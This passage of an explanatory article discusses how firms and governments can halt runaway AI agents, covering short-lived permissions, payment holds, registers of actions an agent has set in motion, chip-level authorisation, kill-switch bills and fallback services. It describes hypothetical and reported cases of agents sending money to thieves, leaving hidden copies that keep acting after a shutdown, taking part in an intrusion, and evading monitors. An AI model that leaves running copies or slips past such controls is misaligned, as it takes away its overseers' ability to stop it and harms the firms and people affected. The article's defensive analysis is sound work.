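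Perez wants the law to require holding periods, but only for actions whose possible harm justifies the delay, and with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.

With escrow, a third party keeps the buyer's money until agreed conditions are met. This helps when a supplier wants payment in advance, because the supplier doesn't yet have the money when staff cut off the agent. If a named employee must approve the goods before the escrow company pays, staff can withhold approval while they investigate. If the escrow company pays as soon as the courier records a delivery, the payment goes ahead without the agent. The firm may still owe the supplier damages if staff stop the payment, since escrow doesn't cancel the contract.

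### An example with 30-day and 1-hour permissions

Suppose a firm's agent holds 20 permissions for outside services and pays out $10,000 an hour, day and night. It begins sending all the money to a thief's accounts. Staff cut it off after 36 hours but miss a copy on a rented server. The copy has the same permissions and continues the payments.

The firm issued the permissions at different times, so on average they are halfway through their terms at the cut. Nobody renews them afterwards. If staff also revoked nothing, this is roughly how many would still work:

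| Time after the cut | 30-day permissions | 1-hour permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 0 |
| 1 day | 19 | 0 |
| 15 days | 10 | 0 |
| 30 days | 0 | 0 |

Suppose staff find the copy 12 hours after the cut, revoke its permissions and cancel every payment still on hold. The copy's payment permission was halfway through its term at the cut, so it had 15 days left if the term was 30 days, or 30 minutes if the term was one hour.

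| Permission lasts | Payments wait | Money lost | Money saved by cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | No | $480,000 | $0 |
| 30 days | 24 hours | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| 1 hour | No | $365,000 | $0 |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | $240,000 | $125,000 |

The shorter permission saves $115,000 by stopping the copy after half an hour, but only if there is no hold. With a hold, staff cancel all the copy's payments before any go out, so the shorter permission makes no difference to the loss.

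The shorter permission matters more if staff are slow. If they took 48 hours to find the copy, a firm with a 24-hour hold would lose $600,000 with 30-day permissions and $365,000 with 1-hour permissions. In the 1-hour case the hold would save nothing, because the last payment would have left a day before staff found the copy.

Shorter terms make the firm more dependent on its renewal system. Twenty 1-hour permissions need 480 renewals a day, while twenty 30-day permissions need 20 a month. If the renewal system fails for three hours, all the 1-hour permissions lapse within the first hour, and the agent loses each service for an average of two and a half hours. With 30-day permissions, the chance that any of them expires during the failure is about 8%. Renewing each 1-hour permission after 30 minutes would prevent interruptions from failures shorter than half an hour, but a missed copy would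 then have at least 30 minutes left after a cut.

The 24-hour hold delays every legitimate payment by a day unless someone approves an exception. If the agent makes 200 payments a day, 5% of them are urgent, and each approval takes six minutes, the exceptions take an hour of staff time a day. The firm could instead hold only payments to new recipients. That would have caught the payments to the thief's accounts, but it wouldn't catch a payment the firm doesn't owe if it went to a regular supplier.

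### A register of what the agent has started

Staff can use a holding period only if they know what is waiting. Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert told IT Brew that firms should make an inventory of their agents and give each agent's work its own identity. This helps staff find the agents, but after a cut they also need a list of what those agents have started. For the invented manufacturer that cut off its purchasing agent on Tuesday, the list might have looked like this:

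| Action in motion | Next effect | Whom to call | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program on a rented server | Posts files at midnight | Hosting company | Tuesday, before midnight |
| Bank transfer | Leaves on Friday morning | Bank | Thursday, before the bank's cut-off time |
| Order for metal parts | Supplier is already cutting metal | Supplier | As soon as possible |

With this list, staff could have called the hosting company on Tuesday afternoon and prevented the first posting, instead of finding its invoice on Wednesday.

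The agent shouldn't keep the register itself, because it could leave something out or change an entry later. Sherlock also suggests sending an agent's requests to outside tools through a gateway, where the firm can inspect them. The gateway could record each request before passing it on. It would miss anything the agent did by another route, so the firm should also compare the register with its bank statements and invoices.

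Perez points out that anyone who can convincingly imitate an authorised person could misuse a stop command, so the system receiving it must check who sent it. A supplier has the same problem when a caller asks it to cancel an order. The firm can agree in advance with the supplier on who may cancel and how to check their identity, preferably without using the agent's email account. It should also keep a copy of the register and the contacts offline, where staff can read them after disconnecting everything.

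### Code that doesn't check

Leases, holds and caps work only if some system enforces them. An expired login fails because the service refuses it, and a payment waits because the bank or the firm's payment software holds it. Hostile code running by itself on another machine can ignore all of these. Gray and Cheriton designed leases for computers that might crash or lose contact, but not for computers that would deliberately break the rules.

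Even if the manufacturer had given its agent 1-hour permissions for every company system, the program on the rented server would still have posted the files at midnight, because the files were already on that server. A 1-hour login to the partner firm's server could only have limited how long the program had to steal more files.

One way to bind such code is to build the lease into the chip that runs it. In 2024, according to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. If nobody renewed the authorisation, the chip would stop, and so would a runaway copy of an AI that relied on it, even if nobody knew where the copy was. Perez notes that this reverses the usual default, under which a system runs until somebody orders it to stop. The result would still depend on who decides on renewals and what evidence they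 have.

Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank acknowledges that they would need better protection against attackers. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips had the mechanism. The mechanism wouldn't reach AI models running on older chips or on the cheap television boxes that Anthropic tested. It also wouldn't stop ordinary code, which doesn't need an AI chip.

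### Company procedures and drills

OpenAI's new procedure for serious alerts requires an activity to pause unless staff clear it within 30 minutes. This should stop a running test sooner, but it doesn't recover stolen credentials or remove programs the agents have left on other machines.

The procedure also depends on monitoring, since a 30-minute deadline doesn't help against an attack that sets off no alert. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic tried its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results don't show how often real misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

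MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, a product that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials an agent needs, so it can stop a copy of the agent that the halt missed from using services that check those credentials. MuleSoft claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The product wouldn't cancel a payment already scheduled at a bank.

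A firm can test these controls before relying on them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access to its systems and have stopped acting. The agents should be working as a team during the drill, because OpenAI's agents achieved things together in July that tests of single agents could have missed. The article argues that organisations should not give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will stop.

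A drill that checks only whether the agents have stopped could succeed while a payment was still waiting at the bank. The firm could have the agents schedule a $1 transfer, start a harmless timed program on another machine and place a small order with a supplier who knows about the drill. Staff who hadn't been told about these three actions would then cut the agents off and try to find and cancel them all. If the transfer still went out the next morning, the firm would know that its register or its contacts had failed.

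### What the two US bills would stop

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would cover a system if its development used more than $100 million of computing power and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after determining that a serious incident had occurred. A company that disobeyed could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

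All four abilities the bill requires concern the running system. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which could help investigators find out what the model had started. It would also have to notify the system's operators and users where practicable. A supplier filling a purchase order from the AI is neither an operator nor a user, so the bill wouldn't require anyone to tell the supplier.

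The Secretary's order "may include" the four listed actions, so it might also be able to require a company to cancel pending payments. But the bill would not require the company to keep a record of those payments or be able to cancel them. Government inspectors would check that the company had carried out the order, so a company ordered only to shut down could pass inspection while the AI's programs were still running elsewhere.

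The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its own role in the intrusion. The bill excludes incidents inside structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the intrusion began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, its lead sponsor, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

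Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. On September 16, 2026, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul's objection blocked the request. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could cause further delay.

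Kennedy would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. They know their systems best, but they also lose money and reputation by stopping them. As Kennedy describes it, the bill covers the model itself but not payments or programs the model had already sent out. In comments to Politico quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and wanted continuous automated monitoring. Monitoring could also help with a register if it covered what agents send out as well as how they behave.

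A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, comes closer to requiring an inventory. Announced on September 9, it would have the US standards agency NIST write guidelines on how organisations should track agents and monitor their actions. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors had not formally introduced it by mid-September.

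### What existing rules require

Perez's survey of forty laws, standards and company policies found binding stop requirements in only seven. He counted laws that legislatures had passed even if they were not yet in force. Three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation:

- The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure. The company using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. Public authorities can take a system off the market but can't order anyone to press the button.
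- South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Government agencies can also require a suspension or recall.

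The other four act on a service or its use. For example, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, and to remove it. Of the provisions Perez describes, this comes closest to dealing with effects already sent out. But it applies only to content, so it wouldn't stop a scheduled payment or an order at a factory. None of the seven expressly requires a company to list or cancel what its agent has already started.

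Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying the development or release of a dangerous model, but not for halting one already running. OpenAI's new alert procedure partly fills this gap for its internal tests, though the company can change it at any time.

### Keeping services running during a stop

A duty to stop AI systems could harm people who depend on them. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exempt small developers. But a hospital's software may run on a large developer's model, so an order against that developer could still affect patients.

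A stop can also reach much further than its purpose requires. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1.

Perez wants the law to limit this kind of disruption. He would let a public agency order computing providers, model hosts and the operators of agents' gateways to interrupt a particular activity if necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. The order would have to limit the effects on other users and set conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary.

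He would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. Physical equipment under an agent's control would need a manual stop that anyone nearby could use. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they could restore them. The House bill would have the Secretary consider backup systems and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which is a weaker duty than having backups ready.

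Fallbacks also let people cut sooner. Suppose a hospital group suspects that an AI system is out of control. If it is, stopping it now would prevent $50 million of harm. Stopping it would cost $10 million in disruption either way, so the group should do it only if it thinks the chance that the system is out of control is above 20%. A fallback that reduces the disruption to $2 million lowers that threshold to 4%, so the group can act on much weaker evidence.

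The fallback has costs, because staff must practise working without the AI and the hospital must maintain equipment it seldom uses. Perez doesn't estimate these costs. He would let each sector set its own minimum service, which makes sense because a hospital can't postpone emergency care as easily as a bank can postpone a loan decision. But a minimum service is meant for a short interruption. If the AI stays off for weeks, patients whose treatment could safely wait a day may be harmed by the delay.
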